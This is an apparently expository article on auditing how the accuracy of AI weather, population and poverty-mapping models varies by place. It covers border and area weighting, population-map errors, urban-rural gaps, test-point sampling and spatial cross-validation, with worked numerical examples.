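| The country with the largest share | The label fits more of the cell | Small countries still disappear |
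| Every country the cell touches | No country disappears | Neighbours share cells, and their scores include areas outside their borders |
| Every country, weighted by its share | A country with many cells gets a more accurate score | A country in a single cell gets the same score as without weights |

SAFE counts a cell in full for every territory it touches, but never twice for the same territory. Masi and Balestriero accept counting some cells more than once because the alternative would leave some territories out of the results. That is a good reason to include those territories, though their scores may not describe them well.

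On a 1.5° grid, 240 cells circle the equator, so each is about 40,075 / 240 ≈ 167 km wide and covers about 27,800 km². Nauru, at 21 km², lies within a single cell and fills less than 0.1% of it. Its score therefore almost entirely reflects the weather over the surrounding ocean. If a forecast missed the heating of the air over the island itself, the score wouldn't show it.

Singapore's main island also fits into one cell, which includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. All three countries get the same error from that cell, but that error makes up nearly all of Singapore's score and very little of Indonesia's. Vatican City's score is that of the cell around Rome. Shared cells can therefore make small countries look more like their neighbours than they are, and SAFE's 231 territory scores are not all independent.

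A finer forecast grid would help only to some extent, because SAFE scores forecasts against ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF gives ERA5's resolution as 31 km. Nauru would fill only about 2% of a cell that size, so a real test for the island would need readings from a local weather station.

### When redrawn borders change the verdict

Geographers call this dependence on boundaries the modifiable areal unit problem. A result for groups of places can change when someone redraws the groups, even if the places stay the same.

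Suppose six cells of equal area lie in a row across two countries. The forecast errors, in °C, are 1, 2, 6, 2, 2 and 2. Country A has the first two cells and country B the last three. Both claim the third cell, where the error is 6. The RMSE of each country then depends on who gets it:

| Treatment of the disputed cell | RMSE in A | RMSE in B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It belongs to A | 3.70 | 2.00 | A is worse by 1.70 |
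| It belongs to B | 1.58 | 3.46 | B is worse by 1.88 |
| It counts for both | 3.70 | 3.46 | A is worse by 0.23 |

For example, A's score in the first row is √((1² + 2² + 6²) / 3) ≈ 3.70. One cell is enough to reverse the result, and SAFE's rule of counting border cells for both countries nearly removes the gap. Real countries usually have more cells, so one cell matters less, but small countries on a coarse grid are similar to this example.

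The size of the groups matters as well as their borders. If an auditor merged A and B into one subregion, its RMSE would be 2.97 and the bad cell would be much harder to notice. SAFE's results show the same effect. For three-day temperature forecasts by GraphCast, an AI weather model, the largest difference between any two groups was 1.07 °C among territories, 0.56 °C among subregions, 0.21 °C among income classes and 0.11 °C between land and water. A set of 231 small groups will nearly always contain more extreme scores than a set of two large ones, so these figures alone don't show that nationality matters ten times as much as land cover.

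No choice of borders removes the problem, but an auditor can limit it. Fixing the groups before looking at any errors prevents anyone from picking the borders that give a preferred answer. A gap is more credible if it persists when the audit is repeated with a second border file, a different rule for shared cells and, if possible, a finer grid. Models also need the same grid for a fair comparison. Masi and Balestriero used 1.5° for every model, even though finer forecasts were available for many, because a change of resolution can put a forecast into different groups.

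### Weighting cells by area

After labelling the cells, the auditor has to average the errors within each group, giving less weight to the smaller cells at high latitudes.

All cells have the same north-south height, but their width shrinks with the circles of latitude, in proportion to the cosine of the latitude. A cell at 60° is half as wide as one at the equator, because cos 60° = 0.5. For small cells, the area is therefore proportional to cos θ, where θ is the latitude of the cell's centre. *Compressing multidimensional weather and climate data into neural networks* (2022) derives its error weights in this way.

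The exact area on a sphere comes from adding up the cosine between the cell's lower edge θ₁ and its upper edge θ₂:

area = R² · Δλ · (sin θ₂ − sin θ₁)

Here R is the Earth's radius and Δλ is the cell's width in longitude, in radians. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a standard benchmark for AI weather models, divides each row's sine difference by the average over all rows, so the weights average 1. *Smoothness Errors in Dynamics Models and How to Avoid Them* (2026) uses the same formula.

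Exact area weights matter at the poles. The 1.5° grid has points at 90°, where the cosine is zero, so cosine weights would exclude them. Their cells reach from 89.25° to 90°, and the sines of those two latitudes differ by 0.0000857. For a cell at the equator the difference is 0.0262, so about 306 polar cells cover the same area as one equatorial cell.

To see the effect on a score, suppose that a model's average squared error is 4 poleward of 60° and 1 everywhere else. A third of the grid's cells are poleward of 60°, but they cover only 13.4% of the Earth's surface:

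- unweighted RMSE = √(0.333 × 4 + 0.667 × 1) ≈ 1.41
- area-weighted RMSE = √(0.134 × 4 + 0.866 × 1) ≈ 1.18

The plain average overstates the error by 19%. If the model were more accurate near the poles, the plain average would understate the error. Weights also matter within groups that span many latitudes, such as Chile, where a cell in the far north covers about 1.7 times the area of one in the far south.

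Sampling test points can introduce the same distortion. Land covers about 29% of the Earth, yet 32% of the 10,000 points in Cai and Balestriero's supposedly uniform sample were on land. Chance would rarely move the share by more than one percentage point. They may have given every grid cell an equal chance of selection, which would oversample Antarctica. A broad definition of land could also raise the share.

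Masi and Balestriero also account for the planet's slight flattening. The Earth's radius is 6,357 km at the poles and 6,378 km at the equator, a difference of about 0.3%. They report that a spherical model overstates the weight of polar cells by 0.7% on a 1.5° grid and by 504% on a 0.25° grid.

The second figure can't be right. Near a pole, the flattened Earth curves like a sphere with a radius of 6,378² / 6,357 ≈ 6,400 km. A sphere with the Earth's total surface area has a radius of 6,371 km. The ratio of the true area of a polar cell to its area on that sphere is therefore

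(6,400 / 6,371)² ≈ 1.009

For ordinary map latitudes, which follow the direction of the local vertical, the sphere understates the weight by about 0.9%, whatever the cell size. For latitudes measured as angles at the Earth's centre, it would overstate the weight by about 0.4%. The published 0.7% is therefore about the right size but probably has the wrong sign, and the 504% is probably a calculation error.

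ECMWF's documentation is ambiguous about which shape to use for the Earth. *Grid geometry* gives a sphere for ERA5 files, while a reply in the ECMWF user forum thread *What spatial reference for ERA5 data?* recommends reading the coordinates on a standard flattened Earth. The choice changes the weights by less than 1%, so spherical weights are good enough for an audit.

SAFE's published scores use the 1.5° grid, so the 504% error doesn't affect them. Even at 0.25°, the row of cells around each pole covers about a millionth of the Earth's surface, so a sixfold error there would barely change any group's score. Anyone who uses SAFE at that resolution should still compare its weights with the sine formula in every row, in case the same error affects larger cells.

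## Dividing places by population density

Weighting errors by area counts a square kilometre of the Sahara as much as one of Cairo. To measure how well a model works for people, an auditor also needs to know where they live. Gridded population maps estimate how many people live in each cell. Auditors can use them to sort cells into groups, such as urban and rural, and to weight errors by population. Mistakes in the population map affect both uses.

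FAIR-Earth includes a population density for every cell, but Cai and Balestriero report no results by density in their paper. In October 2025, Masi and Balestriero listed density as a future addition to SAFE. The evidence on gaps between urban and rural areas therefore comes mostly from other work, especially studies of poverty maps.

### From census totals to grid cells

Census offices usually publish totals for administrative units, not for grid cells, so mapmakers have to spread each total over the cells inside the unit. Leyk, Gaughan and colleagues (2019), in *The spatial allocation of population*, describe how the main maps do this:

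| Map | How it spreads the people in a census unit |
|---|---|
| GPWv4 | Evenly over the unit's land |
| GHS-POP | In proportion to the built-up area visible in satellite images |
| WorldPop | By weights from a machine-learning model that uses buildings, roads, night lights, land cover and terrain |
| LandScan | By weights from similar data, adapted to each country |

LandScan estimates where people are on average over day and night, while the other three mostly map where people live.

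Spreading people evenly across a large unit hides differences in density within it. Suppose a district of 10,000 km² has 100,000 people, of whom 60,000 live in a town of 20 km². The town has 3,000 people per km² and the countryside about 4. GPWv4 would give every cell 10 people per km², so the town would disappear and the countryside would look 2.5 times as dense as it is. A map based on buildings would show the town, but if the satellite images didn't reveal the village houses, the map would place the villagers in the town.

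The blurring varies greatly between countries. In the United States, GPWv4 starts from census blocks, which are small enough for local analysis. In Libya, the census units are so large that Leyk and colleagues recommend analysing the data only by province. FAIR-Earth takes its densities from GPWv4, so its labels have the same weakness. GPWv4 includes a layer giving the average size of the census units, which an auditor can use to flag cells whose density is little more than a provincial average.

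### The dispute over rural undercounts

Testing a population map requires a count that didn't go into making it. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, used the records of dam builders, who have to resettle everyone in the area they flood. They found usable figures for 307 reservoirs in 35 countries. For each one, they took population maps from five to nine years before the dam's completion and added up the people inside the reservoir's outline. They raised these sums by 23%, because the outlines tend to be smaller than the full reservoirs, and compared them with the reported numbers:

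bias = (people on the map − people reported) / people reported

The bias was −53% for WorldPop, −65% for GPW, −67% for GRUMP (an older map that uses night lights to locate towns), −68% for LandScan and −84% for GHS-POP. These figures are only a rough ranking, because the maps cover different years and only 33 reservoirs could be tested on all five. But GHS-POP had the lowest estimate at all 33. WorldPop's bias shrank from about −80% for 2000 to −32% for 2010, the last year in the study.

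All five maps rely on censuses, so Láng-Ritter and colleagues suspected that censuses miss many rural people. Press reports went further and suggested that the world might have billions more people than anyone had counted.

Several of the mapmakers disagreed with the study. In their reply, Uhl, Thomson and colleagues (2026) point out that the maps treat lakes and reservoirs as permanent and leave out buildings that no longer exist. A map of the year 2000 can therefore show nobody living in a valley that was full of villages then but was flooded later. This is a serious objection because every test area in the study later became a reservoir.

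The mapmakers also argue that the maps put most of these people in the wrong cells rather than omitting them. According to WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*, differences between the maps largely disappear when the test area extends 5 km beyond the reservoir. This is limited evidence, because maps that share the same census totals can agree and still all be too low. The mapmakers estimate that reservoirs cause 1.2–1.9% of the world's rural population to be misplaced.

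*Billions uncounted?* (Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues, 2026) raises further problems. At one German reservoir, the builders bought up the settlements soon after the project began, almost 30 years before completion, so the residents had probably left by the date of the map. Láng-Ritter and colleagues got similar results with maps from 10–14 years before completion, but even those maps are too late for a case like this. China accounts for 203 of the 307 reservoirs. Without them, GRUMP's bias shrinks from −67% to −12%, while WorldPop's grows from −53% to −71%. The average bias across maps changes little, but which map is best depends heavily on China.

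The researchers have since added a note to Aalto University's *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*, explaining that the study does not estimate the world total and that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted. The size of any census undercount is unresolved, but both sides accept that these maps can put rural people in the wrong cells.

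A simulation that does not rely on dams also supports this. *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* (2022) built an artificial population for the Khomas region of Namibia, so the true population of every cell was known. Accuracy differed greatly between urban and rural cells, and outdated or inaccurate census data affected it much less.

### How misplaced people distort an audit

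How much misplaced people distort an audit depends on the size of its cells. If a population map places villagers in the nearest town, 3 km away, they will often still be in the same 11 km cell of FAIR-Earth, but they will be in a different cell on a 1 km grid. GPWv4 spreads people evenly within each administrative unit, so it can misplace them by much more, up to the width of a province.

Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a model's average squared error is 1 in urban cells and 2 in rural cells, and a fifth of the cells in each group really belong in the other. The measured errors are then

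- urban: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2
- rural: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8

The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, although the model hasn't changed.

This calculation treats the wrong labels as random, but wrong labels may be most common where the model is least accurate. Zhang, Woods and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the impacts of gridded population model choice*, note that satellites miss settlements under the tree canopy in the Brazilian Amazon and desert buildings made of materials that resemble the ground. A model that predicts wealth from satellite images would probably do badly in the same settlements. If the population map shows them as empty, the model's errors there count as errors on uninhabited land and get no weight in an average weighted by population.

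An auditor can test whether the results depend on the population map by repeating the analysis with a second map made using a different method. The auditor can put cells that the two maps classify differently in a separate group, so that their errors stay visible.

### Ways to cut density into classes

The simplest option is a fixed threshold, such as 300 people per km². It is easy to explain and has the same meaning everywhere. However, it treats an isolated mining camp the same as a district of a large city, and a small error in the population map can move a cell across the threshold.

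Another option is to sort the cells by density and cut the list into bands with equal populations. With four bands, each score describes a quarter of the people. However, the cutoffs change with the area and year, so "the densest quarter" covers a different range of densities in Mongolia than in Bangladesh. The densest band may also contain very few cells, which makes its score unreliable.

The Degree of Urbanisation combines density with the size of a settlement. The European Union, the World Bank, the OECD and three UN agencies developed it, and the UN Statistical Commission endorsed it in 2020. It uses cells of 1 km²:

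- An urban centre is a group of adjoining cells with more than 1,500 people per km² of land and at least 50,000 people in total.
- An urban cluster is a group of adjoining cells with more than 300 people per km² and at least 5,000 people in total.
- All other cells are rural.

Dividing places by population density allows comparisons between countries that national definitions of "urban" do not. Zhang and colleagues report that a Danish settlement needs only 200 inhabitants to count as urban, while a Japanese one needs 50,000 and must also meet a criterion for how its households earn their living.

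The result still depends on the population map. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 16 countries in Africa and the Caribbean, using four maps scaled to the same national totals. On average, 27.5% of people lived in cells whose class differed between maps. Most of the disagreement was between rural areas and urban clusters. In Nigeria alone, the disagreement affected cells with 45.1 million people. The town of Kapoeta in South Sudan was an urban centre on two maps, an urban cluster on the third and mostly rural on the fourth.

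Much of the disagreement came from the "unconstrained" version of WorldPop, which puts some people in nearly every cell. The "constrained" version puts them only where satellites have detected settlements. Without the unconstrained map, the share of people in disputed cells fell to 18.9%. Yet the unconstrained version had the smallest bias in the reservoir study. Spreading people widely puts more of them in places where satellites detect no houses, but it also lowers the density of small towns until they fall below the thresholds. A map that is a good choice for counting rural people can therefore be poor at identifying which places are rural.

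Where an official 1 km census grid exists, as in the European Union, Japan and Australia, Zhang and colleagues recommend using it instead of any modelled map.

The thresholds also stop working on coarse grids. A 0.1° cell at the equator covers about 123 km², so it must contain roughly 37,000 people to reach 300 per km². A town of 20,000 surrounded by empty land in such a cell would count as rural. One of SAFE's 1.5° cells would need 8.3 million people to reach the same density. An auditor with a coarse grid should first classify the 1 km cells and then record what share of each large cell's population is urban.

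### Averaging over people instead of area

To weight errors by population, an auditor multiplies each cell's squared error by the number of people in the cell:

population-weighted RMSE = √(Σ pᵢeᵢ² / Σ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the number of people in cell i and eᵢ is the model's error there. If the map gives densities instead of counts, the auditor has to multiply each density by the cell's land area first.

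The choice of weights can reverse a comparison. Suppose two temperature models have these errors in a region with three zones:

| Zone | Share of area | Share of people | RMSE of model A | RMSE of model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1% | 50% | 3.0 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Farmland | 19% | 40% | 2.0 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Dry rangeland | 80% | 10% | 1.0 °C | 2.0 °C |

For model A, the two averages are

- by area: √(0.01 × 9 + 0.19 × 4 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 1.28 °C
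- by population: √(0.50 × 9 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.10 × 1) ≈ 2.49 °C

Model B's average error is 1.91 °C when weighted by area and 1.56 °C when weighted by population. Model A does better than model B when the errors are weighted by area, but worse when the same errors are weighted by population.

If the population map misses half the people outside the city, the city's share of the mapped population rises from 50% to 67%, and the population-weighted errors become 2.67 °C for A and 1.54 °C for B. Model B's lead grows from 0.93 to 1.13 °C only because the map is wrong. If the two models had been closer, the same fault could have changed which one ranked higher.

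Weighting by population can also hide failures, in this case on the rangeland, where only 10% of the people live, so the auditor still needs a separate score for each density class.

### Poverty maps and the difference between town and country

The 2023 poverty-map study by Aiken and colleagues, which covers ten countries, is still the broadest comparison of urban and rural accuracy. Poverty-mapping models can rank places better across whole countries than within urban or rural areas alone.

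Suppose a country has five towns and five villages, and every town is richer than every village. A model that can only tell towns from villages gives all five towns one value and all five villages a lower one. Its rank correlation with true wealth is 0.87, although it cannot identify the poorest town or the poorest village.

In most of the ten countries, whether a place is labeled "urban" or "rural" is a good indicator of its wealth. The label's correlation with measured wealth was between 0.51 and 0.77 in eight of them, while the full satellite models had correlations of 0.71 to 0.83 across all ten. In India and the United States, the label's correlation was only about 0.3, so the models there must have used other signs of wealth as well.

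In the study's aid simulations, 54–71% of the places chosen for a nationwide programme were actually among the poorest fifth, compared with 46–65% for urban-only programmes and 38–73% for rural-only ones. A government that runs a programme only in its cities therefore shouldn't rely on the national accuracy figure.

National programmes had a different problem with how they split aid between urban and rural areas. In eight countries, rural areas got 1–5 percentage points less of the aid than they would have with the survey data, probably because predictions tend to fall too close to the average, which makes the poorest villages look less poor than they are. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas got 2–3 percentage points too much. Aiken and colleagues suggest that the models there associated buildings with wealth and so missed poor people in cities. They also added random noise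 to the true wealth figures, with the same average size as the models' errors. In these two countries, the noise shifted aid away from rural areas, the opposite of what the satellite models did, so general inaccuracy doesn't explain the result.

They link the two patterns to how closely wealth follows urbanisation in each country. India doesn't fit this explanation well. Wealth and urbanisation are less correlated there than in the Philippines, yet India's rural areas got too little aid.

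The urban and rural labels in this study come from the surveys, not from gridded population maps. This avoids the maps' errors, but "urban" can then mean something different in each country.

### Newer evidence

The same pattern appears in models that use no satellite images. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* tested models that estimate household wealth from phone records in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire. The rank correlation was 0.44–0.60 for the national samples (2026), and 0.33–0.51 among urban areas, and 0.32–0.37 among rural areas.

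In Sri Lanka, *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.756 among rural areas and 0.516 among urban ones. All 1,925 local divisions that fell below the study's poverty threshold were rural. According to the paper, this doesn't mean the cities have no poor people, because its wealth index may not capture urban deprivation. If it doesn't, a model trained on the index can't learn to find the urban poor, and auditing the model against the same index won't reveal the problem.

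Accuracy also depended on the size of the areas. The best models, which combined phone and satellite data, identified 86% of the 25 poorest large divisions but only about 55% of the 100 poorest local ones. A map's accuracy for districts is therefore weak evidence of how well it identifies poor neighbourhoods.

The correlation between predicted and true wealth can be lower within a group of places even when the model's errors are no larger there. Wealth varies less among cities than across a whole country, and this alone lowers the correlation. Suppose predictions equal true wealth plus a random error with a variance of 1. If true wealth has a variance of 4 across the country, the correlation is √(4/5) ≈ 0.89. If its variance among cities is only 1, the correlation there is √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, although the errors are the same size. An auditor measuring a geographic performance gap should therefore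 report the RMSE in each group alongside the correlation. Even if the errors are no larger in cities, the low correlation is a problem for an aid programme limited to them, because the programme has to rank those cities or their neighbourhoods against one another.

Even a model with good national accuracy can be too imprecise for local decisions. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) predicted wealth for about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their model explained 75% of the variation, near the top of the range for such models. Yet a typical 90% prediction interval, the range meant to contain the true value nine times out of ten, was 28.7 points wide. With a poverty line at 20 points, the model classified 20% of poor neighbourhoods as non-poor and 13% of non-poor neighbourhoods as poor.

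Pettersson and colleagues adjusted their intervals to contain the true value 90% of the time across all neighbourhoods. If two thirds of the neighbourhoods were rural, that guarantee could hold even if the intervals contained the true value 95% of the time in rural areas and 80% of the time in cities. An audit of such a map should check the intervals separately in each density class, as it does the errors.

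## Choosing test points: how many, and how far from the training data

After dividing places into groups, an auditor needs enough test points in each group to measure how well the model does there. The location of those points also matters, because models usually do better near their training data. A test set that is closer to that data than the rest of the map will make the model look too good.

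### How many points a group needs

Suppose a land-or-sea model is wrong at a share p of the places in a stratum, and the auditor tests n places chosen independently at random. To get within a margin d of the true error rate 19 times out of 20, the auditor needs

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating an error rate of 20% to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246 test points. Only about 0.64% of the points in a uniform sample fall on islands, so it would need about 38,000 points to include 246 island points.

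For an average loss or squared error, the formula is n = (1.96 · s / d)², where s is the standard deviation of the loss across test points. On islands, s can be large because a model has almost no loss on an island it has learned and a very high loss on one it has missed. If s is 2.5, a margin of d = 0.25 requires 384 test points.

Cai and Balestriero's main search used validation sets of 1,000 to 4,000 points, which would hold only about 6 to 26 island points. If the published island losses came from sets this small, they would be very imprecise. A model that was wrong at three of six points could have a true error rate from 12% to 88%. With 13 wrong out of 26, the range would still be 30% to 70%.

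Cross-entropy makes the problem worse. If a model gives land a probability of 0.001 at an island point, the loss at that point is 6.9. Two or three such mistakes among six points would produce an average loss of 2.3 to 3.5, about the level the paper reports. The rise in island loss between 5,000 and 10,000 training points could therefore be chance, and the negative correlations between land loss and island loss might also describe only a handful of places.

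However, the test sets may have been much larger. Cai and Balestriero scored only countries with more than 100 sampled points, including Honduras. Honduras covers 0.022% of the Earth's surface, so getting 100 points there would take about 450,000 points worldwide. A set of that size would have about 2,900 island points, enough to make the island losses fairly precise. Readers could check this if audits printed the number of test points next to every score.

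### Drawing more points from small groups

Stratified sampling avoids the need for 38,000 points. The auditor chooses how many points to take from each stratum and picks them at random within it. For example, the auditor could take 400 points each from islands, other land and sea, for a total of 1,200. A uniform sample of the same size would have about eight island points.

The combined sample no longer resembles the globe, so a global score has to weight each stratum's error by its true share of places. Suppose the model is wrong at 50% of island points, 5% of other land points and 2% of sea points:

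| Stratum | True share | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 0.64% | 50% | 0.32 points |
| Other land | 28.40% | 5% | 1.42 points |
| Sea | 70.96% | 2% | 1.42 points |

The overall error rate is 3.2%. An unweighted average over the 1,200 points would be 19%, because a third of them are on islands. If strata overlap, the auditor can instead weight each point by one divided by its chance of selection. An island point that was 50 times as likely to be sampled as a sea point then gets a fiftieth of the sea point's weight.

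Unequal weights make the global score less precise. Zaytar, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Mapping Evaluation under Sampling Bias*, measure this loss with a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, where w_i is the weight of point i:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The result is an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted points that would give about the same precision. In the example, it is about 685 out of 1,200. This loss of precision is small relative to the benefit of having a usable island score.

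When a reference map already covers every cell, as FAIR-Earth's does, an auditor can score all of the roughly 41,000 island cells except those used for training. Stratified sampling saves the most work when each label requires a field visit or an expert's time.

### Uniform on the grid or uniform on the sphere

"Uniform" sampling can mean that every grid cell has the same chance of selection or that every square kilometre does. Cells in a latitude-longitude grid shrink toward the poles, so giving each cell an equal chance puts about six times as many points on each square kilometre at 80° latitude as at the equator. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, lists equal-area grids, such as HEALPix, that avoid this.

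An auditor can also sample the sphere directly by drawing the longitude at random and computing the latitude as

latitude = arcsin(2u − 1)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. A tenth of the points then lie north of 53° N. If the auditor picked grid cells with equal chances instead, a tenth would lie north of 72° N.

In Cai and Balestriero's sample, 32% of the points are on land, which suggests that they picked grid cells, since that would put roughly a third of the points on land. Sampling grid cells underrepresents islands in particular, because many are in the tropics. At Fiji's latitude, it gives about a third fewer points per square kilometre than sampling the sphere uniformly. Weighting by cell area corrects the average but doesn't replace the missing island points.

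### When test points repeat one another

The figure of 246 assumes independent points. If the auditor selects each point at random and independently from the whole stratum, the selection makes the points independent, even if two of them are neighbours. *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues, 2021) explains why points in such a sample don't have to be far apart, although some researchers think they do because of spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values or errors.

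But much test data comes in clusters, such as household surveys that visit 25 homes in each village. Autocorrelation then makes the extra points in a cluster partly redundant. For clusters of m points each, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of two points in the same cluster. Take 250 test points on ten islands, with 25 on each and a correlation of 0.5:

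n_eff = 250 / (1 + 24 × 0.5) ≈ 19

The margin around a 20% error rate grows from 5 percentage points to 18. Testing more islands would narrow it, but adding points on the same ten islands would hardly help, because the effective sample size, n_eff, can never exceed 10 / 0.5 = 20.

The same caution applies to an auditor who has scored every island cell. The score is exact for this model and this map, but the strength of the evidence that the method does badly on small islands in general depends on the number of separate islands, not the number of cells.

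### The block bootstrap

In practice, the correlation between errors varies with distance and is awkward to put into a formula. A block bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole groups of neighbouring points:

1. Plot how much the errors at two points differ, on average, against the distance between the points. The distance at which the curve levels off is the range of the autocorrelation.
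2. Divide the test points into blocks wider than that range. For islands, a block might be a whole archipelago.
3. Draw blocks at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original data. Some blocks will appear twice and others not at all.
4. Recompute the score of every stratum, and the gap between strata, from the points in the drawn blocks.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

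Suppose a model has error rates of 0, 0, 10, 10, 20, 20, 40 and 60% in eight archipelagos, with 20 test points in each. The average is 20%. Treating the 160 points as independent gives an interval of about 14% to 26%. Resampling whole archipelagos gives about 8% to 34%.

Even this interval can be too narrow. Zaytar and colleagues tested a block bootstrap on simulated field surveys where they knew the true score. For the most misleading surveys, the 95% intervals contained the true score in only 80% of runs. Those estimates relied on a few heavily weighted labels and still had some bias, which a bootstrap can't remove. A block bootstrap also works poorly with very few blocks, so data from three archipelagos would be too little for a reliable interval.

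### Random test points and distant ones

Most developers have no separate test sample, so they use cross-validation. They split their data into parts called folds, train a model on all folds but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has served as the test. Random cross-validation assigns points to folds at random, so most test points have training points close by. Spatial cross-validation instead holds out whole blocks or clusters, or removes all training points within a certain distance of each test point.

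The choice of test points can change how accurate a map is judged to be. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) predicted forest biomass in central Africa. They used measurements of 11.8 million trees, combined into about 60,000 cells of 1 km, and their model had 36 predictors from satellite images, climate and terrain.

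| Test | Variation explained | RMSE (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 53% | 56.5 |
| 44 spatial clusters | 14% | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the training average | – | 82.0 |

Biomass was correlated between cells up to about 120 km apart, so randomly chosen test cells were rarely far enough from training cells to be independent of them. Ploton and colleagues measured the effect of distance by testing the model on 1,000 cells and removing training data within an increasing radius of each one. The model explained 50% of the variation in biomass when no surrounding data was removed, about 15% at a radius of 50 km, and almost nothing beyond 100 km.

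A model that used only coordinates did about as well as the biomass model at every distance. A model could also predict a cell's location to within about 25 km from the satellite and climate data. The biomass model seems to have used its predictors mainly to identify a location and then output a value similar to those nearby. The common check for a spatial pattern in the errors from random cross-validation would not have revealed this, because the errors showed no such pattern.

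### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Wadoux and colleagues object that spatial cross-validation leaves the many map cells close to training data out of the test, although a map's accuracy is its average error over all its cells. It also removes whole environments from the training data, so the model has to predict in conditions it would have been trained on in normal use.

They tested this on an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon, which they treated as the truth. They drew 500 training cells, trained a model, compared several estimates of its RMSE with the true value, and repeated the process 500 times for each of three sampling patterns. A separate random test sample gave the correct RMSE on average for all three patterns. Random cross-validation was nearly right when the training cells were spread over the whole area, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered.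 The two spatial methods, which kept test and training data about 350 km apart, overestimated the error in every case.

This is strong evidence against using spatial cross-validation by default, but it doesn't rescue the random test in central Africa, where the data were heavily clustered and large areas had none. Ploton and colleagues' figures show how much depends on the map. Suppose the RMSE is 56.5 in cells near the training data and 82 in remote ones. If 90% of the map's cells are near, the true RMSE is

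√(0.9 × 56.5² + 0.1 × 82²) ≈ 59.5

If only 30% are near the training data, the figure is about 75. For both maps, the random test gives 56.5 and the clustered test gives 77.5, so each test is roughly right for one map and badly wrong for the other.

Wadoux and colleagues recommend collecting a probability sample, in which every place has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Meyer and Pebesma (2022) reply to both sides in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*. They accept that a probability sample is the best solution but doubt that anyone will ever collect one worldwide for something like soil. Existing global data are concentrated in Europe and North America.

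Meyer and Pebesma instead favour making cross-validation resemble the real task. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called nearest-neighbour distance matching. It measures how far each place on the map is from its nearest training point. It then tries many ways of dividing the data into folds and keeps the one whose distances between test and training points are most similar to those on the map. The folds are nearly random when the data are evenly spread and widely separated when the data are clustered.

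Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, reran the Amazon simulation with four sampling patterns. Distance matching gave reliable estimates for three of them. In the fourth, the model had to predict a region with no training data, and every form of cross-validation was too optimistic. Linnenbrink and colleagues agree with Wadoux and colleagues that only a probability sample guarantees an unbiased estimate. The two groups disagree about what to do without one, and the simulations support distance matching over both random folds and fixed blocks.

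### Distance is only part of the mismatch

Test points at the right distance from the training data can still be unrepresentative of the region. Zaytar and colleagues simulated field surveys in five European regions where official registers list the crop on every declared parcel. In Goriška, Slovenia, the simulated surveyors favoured large parcels. The score was macro-F1, which averages over the crop classes and falls with both missed and false detections (1 is perfect). Random cross-validation overestimated it by 0.19 and cross-validation with 5 km blocks by 0.18, because both tested the model almost entirely on large parcels.

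Weighting reduced the error to about 0.07. Zaytar and colleagues trained a second model to distinguish surveyed parcels from a random sample of all parcels. If this model gives a surveyed parcel a probability q of being surveyed, that parcel gets a weight of (1 − q)/q. A typical surveyed parcel with q = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.11, while a rare one with q = 0.2 gets 4. The team chose regions where they expected large errors, so the usual benefit is probably smaller.

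In Kenya, they applied the method to crop labels from cameras on the helmets of people travelling along roads. The score fell from 0.93 with random folds to 0.76 with blocks and 0.61 with weights. Weighting can't make up for places that nobody surveyed. The 2,478 labels had an effective sample size of only 20, so the weighted score has an interval of 0.34 to 0.82.

The correction can also lower the estimated error. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, mapped nitrogen dioxide in Germany from 503 monitoring stations, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. They weighted the test errors to match the whole country in population density, terrain and distance to the nearest station. This typically lowered the estimated RMSE by 15–35%, because pollution is harder to predict in cities and the stations overrepresent them.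 The effective sample size was 63. The lower estimate averages the error over Germany's area, so it would be a poor guide to the error where most Germans live.

Reporting both random and spatial results is useful, but the true performance can lie outside the range between them. In Goriška, both scores were too high by almost the same amount. This is also evidence against the common practice of treating the two results as bounds, as *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) does.

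### The area of applicability

For some places, no rearrangement of the existing data can provide a fair test. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose marking them on the map. Their area of applicability is the area where the error from cross-validation should hold on average. An auditor can find it as follows:

1. Put all predictors on the same scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
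2. Multiply each predictor by its importance in the model.
3. For each place on the map, find the distance to the most similar training point, measured across these predictors instead of in kilometres.
4. Divide this by the average distance between training points. The result is the dissimilarity index. For example, a distance of 2.46 and an average of 2.29 give 1.07.
5. Calculate the index for every training point too, using only points in other folds. Places whose index is higher than that of 95% of the training points are outside the area.

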